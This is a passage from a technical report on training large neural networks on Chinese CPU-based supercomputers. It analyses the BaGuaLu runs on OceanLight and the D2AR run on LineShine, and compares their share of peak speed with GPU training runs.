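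Distance matters more between chips, because OceanLight's nodes are grouped into supernodes of 256, and the links between supernodes have only 3/16 of the bandwidth of the links within them. BaGuaLu used the equivalent of 375 supernodes. If every node sent equal amounts of data to all the others, 99.7 percent of the traffic would leave its supernode and have to share the lower-bandwidth links.

### Running each chip as one computer

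A programmer can run six processes (copies of the program) on an SW26010-Pro, one on each core group, or a single process across all six groups. BaGuaLu used one process per node.

Running one process per node instead of one per core group saves memory, because each process needs its own copy of any layers that are not split across nodes. If those layers had a billion parameters, one copy with its optimiser data would take 16 GB, all of a core group's memory. It also simplifies communication, because an all-to-all exchange among 96,000 processes involves up to 9.2 billion separate messages, while one among 576,000 would involve 36 times as many.

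The disadvantage is that each operation has to use six core groups whose memories are physically separate. Software can reduce this problem by choosing which memory segment to put data in. Data that only one group uses can go in a segment that lies entirely in that group's memory. A large matrix can go in a segment that spreads consecutive blocks over all six memories, which lets the chip read it through all six memory controllers at once, at 307 GB/s instead of 51 GB/s.

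The team wrote its own routines for the operations in a transformer, about 60,000 lines of code. Its matrix multiplication routine (GEMM) reached 85.8 percent of the chip's half-precision (16-bit) peak, or about 47 teraFLOP/s. That is an excellent result for a chip with such slow main memory, and it shows that the programmers had largely managed to supply the compute cores with data fast enough. The figure is for one operation on one node, so it excludes time spent on communication between nodes.

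### Dividing the model with MoDa

The team divided the model using a method called MoDa, which combines expert parallelism with data parallelism. Every node has a full copy of the attention layers and the other parts that all tokens use. The experts, which hold nearly all the parameters, are spread across the nodes. All-to-all exchanges send the tokens' vectors to the experts and return the results.

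At the end of each training step, all nodes sum their gradients for the shared layers with an all-reduce. An expert's gradients need an all-reduce only among the nodes that hold copies of that expert, and if there is just one copy, they never leave the node. This greatly reduces communication between nodes in the 174-trillion-parameter model. Spread evenly, its parameters come to 1.8 billion per node, with 3.6 GB of 16-bit gradients. A ring all-reduce of those gradients would make each node send about 7.2 GB in every step.

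MoDa doesn't need the tensor or pipeline parallelism that Fugaku-LLM relied on, because a node's 96 GB of memory can hold all the shared layers and the model grows by adding experts instead of enlarging its matrices. The difficulty is instead in the all-to-all exchanges, the kind of traffic that OceanLight's network handles worst. Keeping each set of experts inside one supernode would avoid the slow links, but a supernode's 256 nodes have only enough memory for about 1.3 trillion parameters at 16 bytes each.

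### ParO and SWIPE

Copying the shared layers to every node wastes memory. The optimiser's data takes up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter, and with plain data parallelism all 96,000 nodes would store the same data and perform the same update. With ParO, the team's distributed optimiser, each node stores the optimiser data for only one slice of the parameters, updates that slice, and sends the new values to the others. Microsoft's ZeRO uses the same idea on GPUs.

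For a billion shared parameters, the division would reduce memory use from 16 GB per node to little more than 4 GB. It would also save time, because Adam has to read and rewrite all its data in every step. Just reading 16 GB takes an SW26010-Pro 52 milliseconds.

SWIPE deals with a problem specific to mixture-of-experts models. Some experts receive more tokens than others, and the exchange that returns the results cannot finish until the busiest expert does. If one expert receives twice the average number of tokens, nearly all the others sit idle for half of that stage.

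With tens of thousands of experts, even a router that chose among them at random would cause delays. If it sent an average of 100 tokens to each of 96,000 experts, the busiest would typically receive about 145. Many earlier systems set a limit for each expert and let the excess tokens skip the layer. SWIPE also sets a limit but moves the excess tokens to experts with spare capacity, so that all of them do the same amount of work.

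The reassigned tokens go to experts that the router did not choose for them. This guarantees an even load and therefore good speed, but it could make the model worse, especially early in training, when the router's choices are most uneven. Measuring how much worse would require a long training run and a test of the finished model.

### How fast the 14.5-trillion-parameter model trained

The team used layer-wise mixed precision, which sets the number format separately for each layer. Sensitive layers can use FP32, while the rest run in half precision (16-bit). Running every layer in half precision would be fastest, but some calculations would lose too much accuracy.

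The run sustained 1.002 exaFLOP/s across 96,000 nodes, or 10.4 teraFLOP/s per node. Each node has a half-precision peak of 55.3 teraFLOP/s, which gives a combined peak of 5.3 exaFLOP/s, so the run used about 19 percent of the peak. Press reports such as Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* gave the same 5.3 exaFLOP/s as the machine's "AI" performance, but no training run came near it.

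The 19 percent figure somewhat understates how much of the available speed the run used, because the run mixed number formats. For example, if a tenth of the operations ran in FP32, the hardware's maximum speed would be 4.1 exaFLOP/s and the run would have used 25 percent of it, assuming an FP32 peak of 13.8 teraFLOP/s per chip. With the peak of 27.6 teraFLOP/s that Lockwood also lists, from another source, the share would be 21 percent. The Next Platform presumed that the whole run was in FP32, but Ma and Zhai say on the project's web page, *BaGuaLu*, that it used mixed precision. A pure FP32 run would have had to reach about 75 percent of the peak based on the lower FP32 figure, which is hardly plausible for a model with so much communication.

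Each node averaged 22 percent of the speed of the team's best GEMM. At that GEMM's speed, all the arithmetic would have taken less than a quarter of the time. Communication, smaller or slower matrix products, FP32 layers and operations limited by memory took up the rest.

OceanLight had already run faster when simulating a quantum computer. Lockwood notes that the simulation, which won the Gordon Bell Prize, reached 1.2 exaFLOP/s in FP32. That was 20 percent faster than BaGuaLu, despite the slower number format, and using about 12 percent more nodes would not explain the difference. Work that divides into large independent pieces suits this machine better than a mixture-of-experts model does.

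The team also tested weak scaling, which suits a mixture-of-experts model because new nodes can hold new experts while the work per token stays the same. Ma and Zhai call the system's performance and scalability "decent". Weak-scaling efficiency measures only the losses from adding nodes, so a program that is slow on a few nodes can still scale perfectly.

### Why 174 trillion parameters fit

The 96,000 nodes have 9.2 petabytes of memory in total, of which about 8 petabytes were available to the training program. That is about 46 bytes for each of the 174 trillion parameters. A parameter with its gradient and optimiser data takes about 16 bytes, so the model needed 2.8 petabytes, or 29 GB per node. The remaining 54 GB per node had to hold the shared layers, the activations, and the buffers for sending and receiving tokens.

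The table shows the same calculation for the three model sizes the team used. It includes only the 16 bytes per parameter, so real runs would need more nodes than the minimum shown.

| | 1.93 trillion | 14.5 trillion | 174 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team used it for | convergence test | speed test | test of capacity |
| Memory for parameters and optimiser | 31 TB | 232 TB | 2,784 TB |
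| Fewest nodes that could hold one copy | about 370 | about 2,800 | about 33,000 |
| Parameters per node, one copy on 96,000 nodes | 20 million | 151 million | 1.8 billion |

OceanLight can hold many copies of the 14.5-trillion-parameter model, so each all-to-all exchange could involve a few thousand nodes instead of the whole machine. It has room for very few copies of the 174-trillion-parameter model. That model almost certainly trained more slowly, because its exchanges had to span at least a third of the machine and each node had 12 times as many parameters to update. Ma and Zhai give a speed only for the smaller model, and say that BaGuaLu "has the capability to train" the larger one.

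### Whether a usable model resulted

Holding a model in memory and running training steps shows that the software works, but the parameters start out as random numbers and become useful only after training on a great deal of text. Ma and Zhai do not report how many steps or tokens they used to train any of the three models. They also do not offer the models for download or report results on tests of the models' abilities.

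The best evidence that the system could learn comes from the smallest model. The Decoder reports that in an initial test it outperformed Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. A convergence test like this checks whether the loss falls as it should. Success means that the half-precision layers, reassigned tokens and gradient exchange did not break the training, at least during the test.

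Finishing the 174-trillion-parameter model would have been a much larger job. If each token used 10 billion of its parameters, or one in 17,400, training on the 380 billion tokens used for Fugaku-LLM would take about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, or only six hours at 1.002 exaFLOP/s. But each parameter would process just 22 million tokens on average, compared with all 380 billion in Fugaku-LLM. Matching that would take more than 12 years. A mixture-of-experts model does not need that much training, since its experts specialise, but a network this large would still learn little in a few hours.

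A Chinese supercomputer may have produced a more practical model a year earlier. In June 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), one of the institutions behind BaGuaLu, launched Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters. It could write poems, answer questions and generate images. In *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, Du (2021) attributes BAAI's quick progress partly to its access to Chinese supercomputing clusters, which it had because members had worked on the national machines. BAAI's software for mixture-of-experts models, FastMoE, ran on both supercomputers and ordinary GPUs.

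Tsinghua University describes one of Wu Dao's component models, Wen Hui, as "partly trained" on the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, which suggests that the large model was of some use. However, neither Du nor Hua (2021), in the launch report *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布*, names the supercomputer. Wu Dao 2.0 is therefore only weak evidence of what a Sunway machine can produce.

Some of the same researchers used GPUs for their next large language model. Ma and Zhai helped develop GLM-130B, which uses all of its 130 billion parameters to process every token. According to *GLM-130B* (2022), the team had 60 days on 96 servers with eight NVIDIA A100s each and trained on 400 billion tokens, about half Chinese and half English. Training took roughly 3.1 × 10^23 operations, an average of at least 60 petaFLOP/s. The developers released the model, which allowed others to test it.

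OceanLight would have done the same amount of arithmetic in under four days at BaGuaLu's speed. A dense model would have needed the work divided differently and might have run faster or slower, and the researchers may not have been able to reserve nearly the whole machine again. Still, people who knew how to train on OceanLight preferred 768 GPUs for a model they meant to publish.

### The comparison with a brain

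The general press reported on the runs in June 2022. The Star's *China supercomputer achieves global first with ‘brain-scale’ AI model* (2022), reprinted from the South China Morning Post, said the machine had run a model "as sophisticated as a human brain". The original article suggested self-driving cars and facial recognition as possible uses.

The models' parameter count is comparable to the number of synapses (the connections through which nerve cells signal to each other) in a human brain. Estimates of that number range from about 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, so 174 trillion is within the range but only about a sixth of the highest estimate.

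A model with as many parameters as a brain has synapses is not necessarily as sophisticated as a brain. A parameter is a single number that stays fixed during use, while a synapse's effect depends on timing, chemistry and recent activity. More importantly, a model's sophistication depends on the values of its parameters. If the largest model ran for only a few training steps, its values had hardly changed from their random starting point, whereas a brain's connections are the result of years of learning.

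Parameter counts are also easy to inflate in a mixture-of-experts model. Doubling the number of experts doubles the parameters but leaves the arithmetic per token unchanged, so the maximum size depends mainly on memory. In 2021, Alibaba trained a 10-trillion-parameter model on 512 GPUs within 10 days. BaGuaLu's speed-test model had less than 1.5 times as many parameters but ran on almost 200 times as many processors. Operations per second are therefore a better measure of what the Sunway team achieved than parameter count.

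The Star also reported that the run put OceanLight on a par with Frontier, the American supercomputer that had just topped the TOP500. Frontier's 1.102 exaFLOP/s was close to BaGuaLu's 1.002, but Frontier was running the Linpack benchmark in FP64. BaGuaLu did much of its arithmetic in half precision, where OceanLight's peak is four times its FP64 peak. The training run is therefore not evidence that OceanLight matched Frontier in FP64, though OceanLight may well have done so, since its theoretical peak in that format is about 1.5 exaFLOP/s.

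### AI training on OceanLight since BaGuaLu

Most later AI work on OceanLight has been scientific. In April 2022, *$2^{1296}$ Exponentially Complex Quantum Many-Body Simulation via Scalable Deep Learning Method* presented a neural network for simulating many interacting quantum particles. With 1,296 particles that each have two possible states, there are 2^1296 combinations, far too many to list. The network learns to estimate how much each combination contributes, so the program needs to calculate only a sample. The Next Platform's *China Stretches Another AI Framework To Exascale* reports that this project was separate from BaGuaLu. According to the researchers, the machine's AI software had greatly improved by then.

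A later program applied a neural network to the electrons in molecules, the same kind of problem that QChem-Trainer solves on Fugaku. Tom's Hardware's *China's supercomputer breakthrough uses 37 million processor cores* reports 92 percent strong-scaling efficiency and 98 percent weak-scaling efficiency, which are excellent for a run on almost the whole machine. As with QChem-Trainer, though, each node can do much of the work on its own samples and does not have to send tokens to experts on other nodes.

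Other projects put neural networks inside weather and climate simulations to approximate processes too small or too complicated to calculate directly. *An AI-Enhanced 1km-Resolution Seamless Global Weather and Climate Model* describes a simulation that ran on 34 million cores and reproduced extreme rainfall in northern China. *AP3ESM* (2025) presents a model of the atmosphere, land, ocean and sea ice that ran on 37.2 million cores and simulated about half a year of climate per day of computing. Most of the computing in these projects goes into the simulation, not into training.

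Work on language models has continued with smaller models and better software. In SWattention (2024), Wu, Zhu and Chen adapted FlashAttention, a method developed for GPUs, to the SW26010-Pro. Ordinary attention writes a score for every pair of tokens to main memory, reads the scores back to turn them into proportions, then writes the proportions to memory and reads them back too. For one attention head, with 8,192 tokens and 16-bit numbers, this moves about 540 MB and takes the chip 1.75 milliseconds. The arithmetic, with vectors of length 128, would take only 0.6 milliseconds at peak speed.

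FlashAttention calculates the scores in small blocks that stay in fast local memory, keeping running totals so that the final proportions are exact. On OceanLight's chip, the new version was about twice as fast as standard attention in FP32 training and 2.5 times as fast in mixed precision. It also handled texts of up to 16,000 tokens without running out of memory. Whole GPT-style models trained at most 1.26 times as fast, because attention is only part of the work.

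*SwFormer* (Wu, Zhu and Chen, 2025) addressed a weakness of the single-process mode that BaGuaLu had used. Most earlier tuning of GEMM and similar operations was for one core group and did not carry over well to all six. SwFormer cuts each operation into small tiles and chooses their shape from speeds measured in advance. This made training GPT-3-style models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters up to 1.27 times as fast as with existing Sunway libraries, including SWattention. SwFormer can also reorder tiles from different operations to keep more of the chip busy, for a further speedup of up to 1.32 times on GPT-style models.

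Multiplying the two best results gives a speed-up of 1.7 times, though the two may not come from the same test. Gains of this size, more than three years after BaGuaLu, mean the existing libraries still left much of the chip's speed unused. The models were more than a thousand times smaller than the 14.5-trillion-parameter model, and the experiments measured training speed, not the quality of a finished model.

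Sunway's technology has moved closer to the GPU approach. *SW-IntraCC* describes a Sunway accelerator card for AI which, like a GPU, is added to a host computer. The card has four core groups on a ring, and the paper describes a way to speed up communication between them when training large models.

The largest recent Chinese training projects have also used accelerators. In *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, James (2026) reports that the team used a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's counterpart to NVIDIA's GPUs. Post-training adapts a trained model to its intended uses and normally takes far less computing than the original training. The team updated all the parameters of a model already in use, with about 1/96 as many processors as the BaGuaLu run.

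## How did LineShine train a model on 40,960 CPUs?

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University and Sun Yat-Sen University, reported training a 6.3-billion-parameter transformer on 20,480 LineShine nodes, which contain 40,960 CPUs. The model is part of D2AR, a system that reconstructs satellite images from very small files. The run sustained 1.54 exaFLOP/s in BF16, or 15.7 percent of those nodes' peak. BaGuaLu had reached about two-thirds of that speed in 2022.

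### The machine

The National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen and the company Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center began developing LineShine in 2023. Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, reports that the centre designed the LX2 processor with Huawei. LineShine's HPL score of 2.198 exaFLOP/s was still the highest in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

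The HPL run solved a system of 37.6 million equations, which takes about 3.6 × 10^22 operations. LineShine therefore did more arithmetic in four and a half hours than all of Fugaku-LLM's training required. The matrix occupies 11.3 petabytes, nearly all of the machine's DDR memory and about eight times its HBM. An LX2 can evidently work near its peak speed on data from the slower DDR memory if the program reuses each number enough times after fetching it.

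LineShine came only fourth on HPL-MxP, which uses the same kind of problem as HPL but allows lower-precision arithmetic. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its score as 7.92 exaFLOP/s, 3.6 times its HPL result. El Capitan, the American machine in second place on the main list, reached 16.7 exaFLOP/s, 9.2 times its HPL result. LineShine could not have gained much more, because the LX2's 16-bit peak is only four times its FP64 peak. LineShine leads a third benchmark, HPCG, with 22 petaFLOP/s, or 0.8 percent of its peak. HPCG does little arithmetic on each number it reads from memory, so every machine spends most of the test waiting for data.

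The nodes communicate over a network called LingQi, a fat tree with four layers of switches. Each node can send 200 GB/s, but the higher layers cannot carry that much from every node at once. Dongarra lists a bandwidth of at least 3.5 petabits per second between the two halves of the machine. If every node in one half sent data to the other at full speed, they would send about 18 petabits per second. The shortfall is about as large as the one between OceanLight's supernodes.

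### Why sources give different sizes

The TOP500 entry lists 13,789,440 cores, or 22,680 nodes at 608 cores per node. *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a brain simulation on LineShine, gives the same number of nodes. But *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), about training a model of the forces between atoms, calls 20,480 nodes "the full machine". Zhang and colleagues also describe their run as full-scale.

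A LineShine cabinet holds 256 nodes, so 20,480 nodes fill exactly 80 cabinets. The two training papers date from April and May, before the June ranking, so the centre may have added cabinets in between. Or it may have offered researchers a round number of cabinets and used nearly the whole machine for HPL. Dongarra mentions more than 90 cabinets, which would hold over 23,000 nodes, so even the HPL run probably didn't use every node.

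D2AR ran on about 90 percent of the nodes in the TOP500 entry. Its 40,960 processors have 304 cores each, or 12.45 million in total. The figure of 2.45 million in some press reports is missing the first digit.

### What the model does

Archives of satellite images now run to hundreds of petabytes, more than most scientists can download or store. D2AR compresses images several thousand times, which destroys most of their detail, and then uses a transformer trained on past images to fill in plausible detail. In one example, it reduces 652 terabytes of images to 139 gigabytes.

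The transformer learns through flow matching. A separate network first converts each training image into a smaller grid of numbers. The training program mixes this grid with random noise, and the transformer learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the image. To reconstruct an image, the program starts from pure noise and moves step by step in the predicted direction. The prediction also depends on the compressed file, the location and the date.

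The network has an unusual purpose but a standard size and shape. It has 36 layers and vectors of length d = 3,840. At 12d² parameters per layer, the total is 6.4 billion, close to the reported figure. The model is dense, meaning every token passes through all the parameters.

### Fast memory that is only fast nearby

Each LX2 has eight clusters of 38 cores. Cozma (2026) reports in *TOP500 at ISC'26* that each cluster physically has 40 cores, with two disabled, presumably so that the manufacturer can still use chips with a few faulty cores. Each cluster has its own 28.5 MB cache, 4 GB of HBM and 32 GB of DDR. The clusters share no chip-wide cache, so speed depends heavily on where a program puts its data, as *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026) points out.

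Zhang and colleagues measured how fast a cluster can read memory at different distances:

| Location of the data | HBM, GB/s | DDR, GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Same cluster | 450 | 125 |
| Another cluster on the same die | 230 | about 125 |
| The chip's other die | 170 | 110 |
| The node's other chip | 45 | 45 |

When eight clusters each read their own HBM, they get a combined 3.6 TB/s, which is 90 percent of the chip's rated bandwidth. A cluster that reads HBM on the other chip gets a tenth of the bandwidth it gets from its own HBM, and barely a third of what it would get from its own DDR.

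A training program can't keep all its data local, because the model and its optimiser data take about 101 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, and a cluster has only 36 GB of memory, counting both kinds.

### Dividing the work to fit the chip

The team ran one process on each cluster, 16 per node. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026) describes a particle-physics code that runs on the LX2 and also ties each process to one cluster and its HBM.

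The four clusters on a die split the work on one image through sequence parallelism. Each takes a quarter of the image's tokens, about 770 if the batch divides evenly, and multiplies their vectors by the weight matrices without using data from the others.

Attention is harder to divide because it compares every token with all the others. It derives three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value goes into the first token's result. The clusters send their keys and values around a ring, through shared memory, until each cluster has compared its queries with all the keys. In the backward pass, they send queries and gradients instead, which cuts the traffic by about half.

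Optimiser data accounts for 76 of the 101 GB. Each group of four nodes splits one copy across its 64 clusters, so each cluster stores about 1.2 GB. BaGuaLu's ParO also split this data, but across the whole machine. Smaller groups need more memory per node but confine part of the communication to a few nodes.

The team compared different groupings on 128 nodes and chose a layout that took 5.33 seconds per training step. When each image was split between two clusters, a step took at least 6.6 seconds, and training ran out of memory if the optimiser groups were small. With eight clusters per image, a step took more than 12.5 seconds regardless of the optimiser grouping. Eight clusters span both dies of a chip, so attention exchanges have to cross the slower link between the dies.

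### Choosing what goes into HBM

Each cluster has 4 GB of HBM, so the program has to leave most data in DDR. Zhang and colleagues timed each type of operation with its inputs and outputs in either memory to see where HBM helped most.

In the forward pass, multiplying by a weight matrix took 6.2 milliseconds from DDR and 5.4 milliseconds from HBM. Matrix multiplication (GEMM) reuses each number so often that faster memory saves little time. The backward pass of attention benefited far more, dropping from 38.0 to 19.5 milliseconds. Moving only the outputs to HBM was enough to cut it to 20.4 milliseconds. Normalisation, which rescales each vector, ran over three times as fast in the forward pass, but it already took less than a millisecond from DDR.

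The team therefore put only attention's outputs in HBM during the forward pass. The program soon converts them from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and can then free the space. In the backward pass, almost everything goes into HBM because most of the data is short-lived. The parameters' gradients have to last until the nodes have exchanged them, so the program moves them to DDR while the clusters on a die are communicating.

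### Feeding the matrix engines

The matrix engines provide nearly all of the LX2's 16-bit speed, but they need a steady supply of numbers in the right order. The team wrote two matrix multiplication (GEMM) routines, one that calculates the result in blocks of 64 rows by 16 columns and one that uses blocks of 16 by 64. The program picks between them based on the shape of the matrices. Either block has 1,024 running sums, which in FP32 exactly fill an engine's 4 KB of storage for results. Keeping the sums in FP32 also avoids the loss of accuracy that made 16-bit training unattractive on Fugaku.

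Each core keeps and reuses the strip of the matrix that supplies the longer side of the block while it streams in the other matrix. Before multiplying, the cores copy both matrices into HBM in the order the engines will use the data.

Long sums can also make the strips too big for the cache. The program uses the cache size to calculate the longest piece it can handle at once. If the matrices are longer than that, it stores the partial sums in HBM and adds to them later.

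Later users may find some of this work easier because of a set of programs Dongarra describes for the LX2's matrix engines and HBM. KirbyMM runs GEMM 1.11 to 1.75 times as fast as the chip vendor's library. SMEAtten, which interleaves matrix instructions with the vector instructions for softmax, runs attention an average of 13.6 times as fast as the best earlier software. Attention probably gained more because it had received much less work, while the vendor had already tuned GEMM fairly well.

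### Software written for GPUs

The team used PyTorch, which is designed for a CPU to prepare operations and a GPU to carry them out. On a GPU cluster, the CPU can choose the next routine and reserve memory while the GPU is still busy. On LineShine, the same processor does both jobs. Zhang and colleagues measured the resulting overhead at 24.2 percent. They moved preparation to a separate thread that runs alongside the arithmetic, which reduced the overhead to 1.9 percent.

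Existing communication libraries also handled BF16 data inefficiently, took little account of which clusters were close together, and were poor at overlapping communication with arithmetic. The team used shared memory for exchanges within a die, started other exchanges as soon as their data was ready, and reserved some cores for communication so that it would not interrupt calculation.

### What each change gained

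The table shows how long a training step took on one node as the team added its changes one by one. The last column is an estimate for the 6-billion-parameter version. It assumes that the efficiency the team reports for the full run is relative to the final single-node time.

| Software | 3 billion parameters, seconds | 6 billion, seconds | 8 billion, seconds | Share of BF16 peak (6 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
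| Vendor's matrix library | 21.56 | 51.31 | out of memory | 2% |
| + HBM placement | 12.74 | 26.32 | 37.15 | 4% |
| + new matrix and vector routines | 3.57 | 7.68 | 10.53 | 13% |
| + communication changes | 3.03 | 6.12 | 8.46 | 17% |
| + new runtime | 2.54 | 4.98 | 7.35 | 21% |

For the 6-billion-parameter model, the changes made training 10.3 times as fast. The largest gain, a factor of 3.4, came from the new routines. This is more than KirbyMM's speedup on GEMM alone, probably because the team also rewrote attention and other operations.

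The order of the changes affects how important each one looks, because overhead takes up a larger share of each step once the arithmetic is faster. The new runtime saved 1.1 seconds per step, which was 19 percent of the step time at that point but would have been about 2 percent of the original 51 seconds.

### From one node to 20,480

In weak-scaling tests, the 6-billion-parameter model was 76 percent efficient on 20,480 nodes. On 4,096 nodes, the smaller model reached 80 percent efficiency at 275 petaFLOP/s, and the larger model reached 70 percent at 295 petaFLOP/s.

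These losses explain only a small part of the low utilisation. With perfect scaling, the full run would have used about 21 percent of peak instead of 15.7 percent. Most of the unused capacity was already unused on a single node.

Zhang and colleagues also give a "peak" speed of 2.16 exaFLOP/s, which they calculated from the time spent on the forward and backward passes alone, leaving out communication and reading data. It is not the speed at the run's fastest moment, and it is far below these nodes' theoretical peak of 9.8 exaFLOP/s. The difference between 2.16 and 1.54 exaFLOP/s means that about 29 percent of each step went to something other than those passes.

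A step on the full machine took about 6.5 seconds, so the delay was nearly two seconds. The model's gradients take up 12.6 GB in BF16, and a ring all-reduce between nodes would take only about 0.13 seconds at LingQi's rated speed, so the network's rated bandwidth can't account for most of the delay. Possible causes include congestion, nodes waiting for slower ones, and the time needed to read images.

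The speed figures come from short tests. For each configuration, the team ran 20 steps and averaged the last ten, which is about a minute of training on the full machine.

### Whether the training worked

Unlike the 174-trillion-parameter BaGuaLu model, D2AR has results on its intended task. In three tests, the team compressed images by factors of 6,000 to 18,000. The transformer's reconstructions looked much closer to the originals than the compression programs' own. On LPIPS, a measure of visible difference where lower is better, the programs alone scored between 0.45 and 0.65, while the transformer's reconstructions scored about 0.11.

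Individual pixels were much less accurate, with a typical error of 15 to 20 percent of the full brightness range, so scientists could not treat the reconstructions as measurements. The reconstructions may still be good enough for recognising types of land. A classifier trained on them scored 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points lower in average precision than one trained on the originals, though the dataset had only 896 images.

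Zhang and colleagues argue that using the full machine also made learning more effective. Starting from the same partly trained model, the full machine reached a certain loss in 50 steps, while four nodes had not reached it after more than 5,000. But the full machine processed 252 million tokens per step, which would take four nodes about 5,000 steps if the work per node was the same in both runs. On that assumption, the full machine had processed roughly 50 times as much data in its 50 steps as four nodes had in 5,000. The comparison shows that a bigger machine processes images faster, but it does not show that the model learns more from each image when batches are large.

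The paper does not give the total length of the training or make clear whether the models in the image tests came from the full-machine run.

### The Gordon Bell Prize

The team wrote its paper for the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for supercomputer applications. According to Dongarra, 14 submissions in 2026 used LineShine. Three became finalists for the main prize and three for a separate climate prize.

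The main prize went to a different LineShine project, a simulation of the electrons in the part of an enzyme that turns nitrogen into ammonia. *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize* (Swayne, 2026) reports that the simulation ran on 20,480 nodes at 1.456 exaFLOP/s in FP64, or 58.9 percent of those nodes' peak, and at 5.626 exaFLOP/s in mixed precision. The mixed-precision speed is over three and a half times D2AR's on the same number of nodes, which suggests that the machine itself was not limiting D2AR's utilisation.

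The winners also tuned their program for a second Chinese supercomputer, so LineShine shares credit for the award. 赵 (2026) reports in *国家超算互联网助两项成果夺冠入围2026年戈登·贝尔奖* that a cluster of 100,000 Chinese accelerator cards supported the project throughout its development.

### What carries over to language models

D2AR is not a language model, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published one trained on LineShine. The training projects in Dongarra's June list of applications are all scientific.

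Much of the engineering would still apply to a dense language model, which uses the same large matrix products, a similar form of attention and the same kind of backward pass. The GEMM routines, HBM placement and new runtime should therefore all help. The main differences inside the network are that a language model's tokens attend only to earlier tokens and that it needs a final layer to predict the next one.

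The batch size is a bigger obstacle. D2AR used batches of 252 million tokens, or about 12,300 per node, while the language-model runs that Zhang and colleagues list for comparison used 4 to 20 million. At 12,300 tokens per node, about 1,600 nodes would be enough for the largest of those language-model batches. If the same batch were spread over all 20,480 nodes, each would process fewer than 1,000 tokens per step, but the nodes would still have to exchange just as many gradients. The 76 percent efficiency is little evidence of how well LineShine would perform under those conditions.

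Training Fugaku-LLM required 3.0 × 10^22 operations, which would take 5.3 hours at D2AR's full speed. On 1,600 nodes at the same utilisation, it would take just under three days, compared with an estimated two weeks on Fugaku.

A larger model would do more arithmetic per token, which would make it easier to keep many nodes busy with an ordinary batch size. However, it would probably also need tensor or pipeline parallelism, and a mixture-of-experts model would need all-to-all exchanges across the whole network. D2AR used none of these. A language-model run also has to keep going for weeks through hardware failures and restarts, which a 20-step test does not measure.

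## Why is so little of the peak speed used, and how much engineering does it take to use more?

The largest training runs on CPU-based supercomputers used roughly 12 to 19 percent of their nodes' 16-bit peak speed, while large 16-bit runs on GPUs and similar chips usually reach 22 to 55 percent. The table below compares them. Most of its GPU figures come from lists that Zhang and colleagues and *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) give for comparison with their own results. The table also includes a run on the American supercomputer Frontier from *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023).

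Megatron-LM is NVIDIA's training software, MegaScale is ByteDance's, and AxoNN is software by Singh and colleagues. MT-NLG is a language model by Microsoft and NVIDIA, and ORBIT-2 is a climate model. CNIS is a Chinese supercomputer with GPU-type accelerators. Each MI250X card contains two dies that work as separate GPUs, and the table gives the number of dies, not cards.

| Run | Processors | Parameters | Speed, petaFLOP/s | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of FP32 peak, for FP32 runs |
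|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabuchi and colleagues | 16,384 A64FX | 7 million | 2.2 | 1% | 2% |
| Fugaku-LLM (estimate) | 13,824 A64FX | 13 billion | 23 | 12.5% | 25% |
| BaGuaLu | 96,000 SW26010-Pro | 14.5 trillion | 1,002 | 19% | |
| D2AR | 40,960 LX2 | 6.3 billion | 1,543 | 15.7% | |
| Interatomic potentials | 40,960 LX2 | 11.5 billion | 1,200 | 12% | 24.4% |
| Interatomic potentials | 45,056 CNIS accelerators | 11.5 billion | 1,048 | 5% | 35.5% |
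| Megatron-LM | 3,072 A100 | 1 trillion | 502 | 52% | |
| MT-NLG | 3,360 A100 | 530 billion | 380 | 36% | |
| MegaScale | 12,288 A100 | 175 billion | 2,166 | 55% | |
| Dash and colleagues | 3,072 MI250X dies | 1 trillion | 188 | 32% | |
| AxoNN | 4,096 A100 | 40 billion | 620 | 49% | |
| AxoNN | 32,768 MI250X dies | 320 billion | 1,381 | 22% | |
| AxoNN | 6,144 H100 | 60 billion | 1,423 | 23% | |
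| ORBIT-2 | 65,536 MI250X dies | 10 billion | 4,100 | 33% | |
| Google | 50,944 TPU v5e | 32 billion | 4,480 | 45% | |

ORBIT-2's utilisation seems to be about 33 percent, rather than the roughly 16 percent that Zhang and colleagues list. Their figure would make it the lowest of the 16-bit GPU runs and put it level with D2AR. The 65,536 processors must be dies, because Frontier, the largest machine with MI250X cards, has fewer than 40,000 cards. The 33 percent is based on each die's 16-bit peak of 191.5 teraFLOP/s, while the 16 percent probably comes from giving each die the peak of a whole card.

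The 2 percent of peak speed that Tabuchi and colleagues reached is the lowest figure on a CPU, but it is weak evidence about language models. They trained a cosmology network with only 7 million parameters. Their batch of about 4,000 samples was also smaller than the number of nodes, so each node had roughly a quarter of a sample to process per step. Fugaku-LLM reached about 12 times that share of peak speed on the same chip.

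### Why efficient scaling can hide slow nodes

Scaling efficiency compares the speed of a large machine with that of a small part of the same machine, so it does not depend on how close each node gets to its peak speed. If one node runs at 2 percent of its peak and 20,000 nodes run 20,000 times as fast, scaling efficiency is 100 percent but utilisation is still 2 percent.

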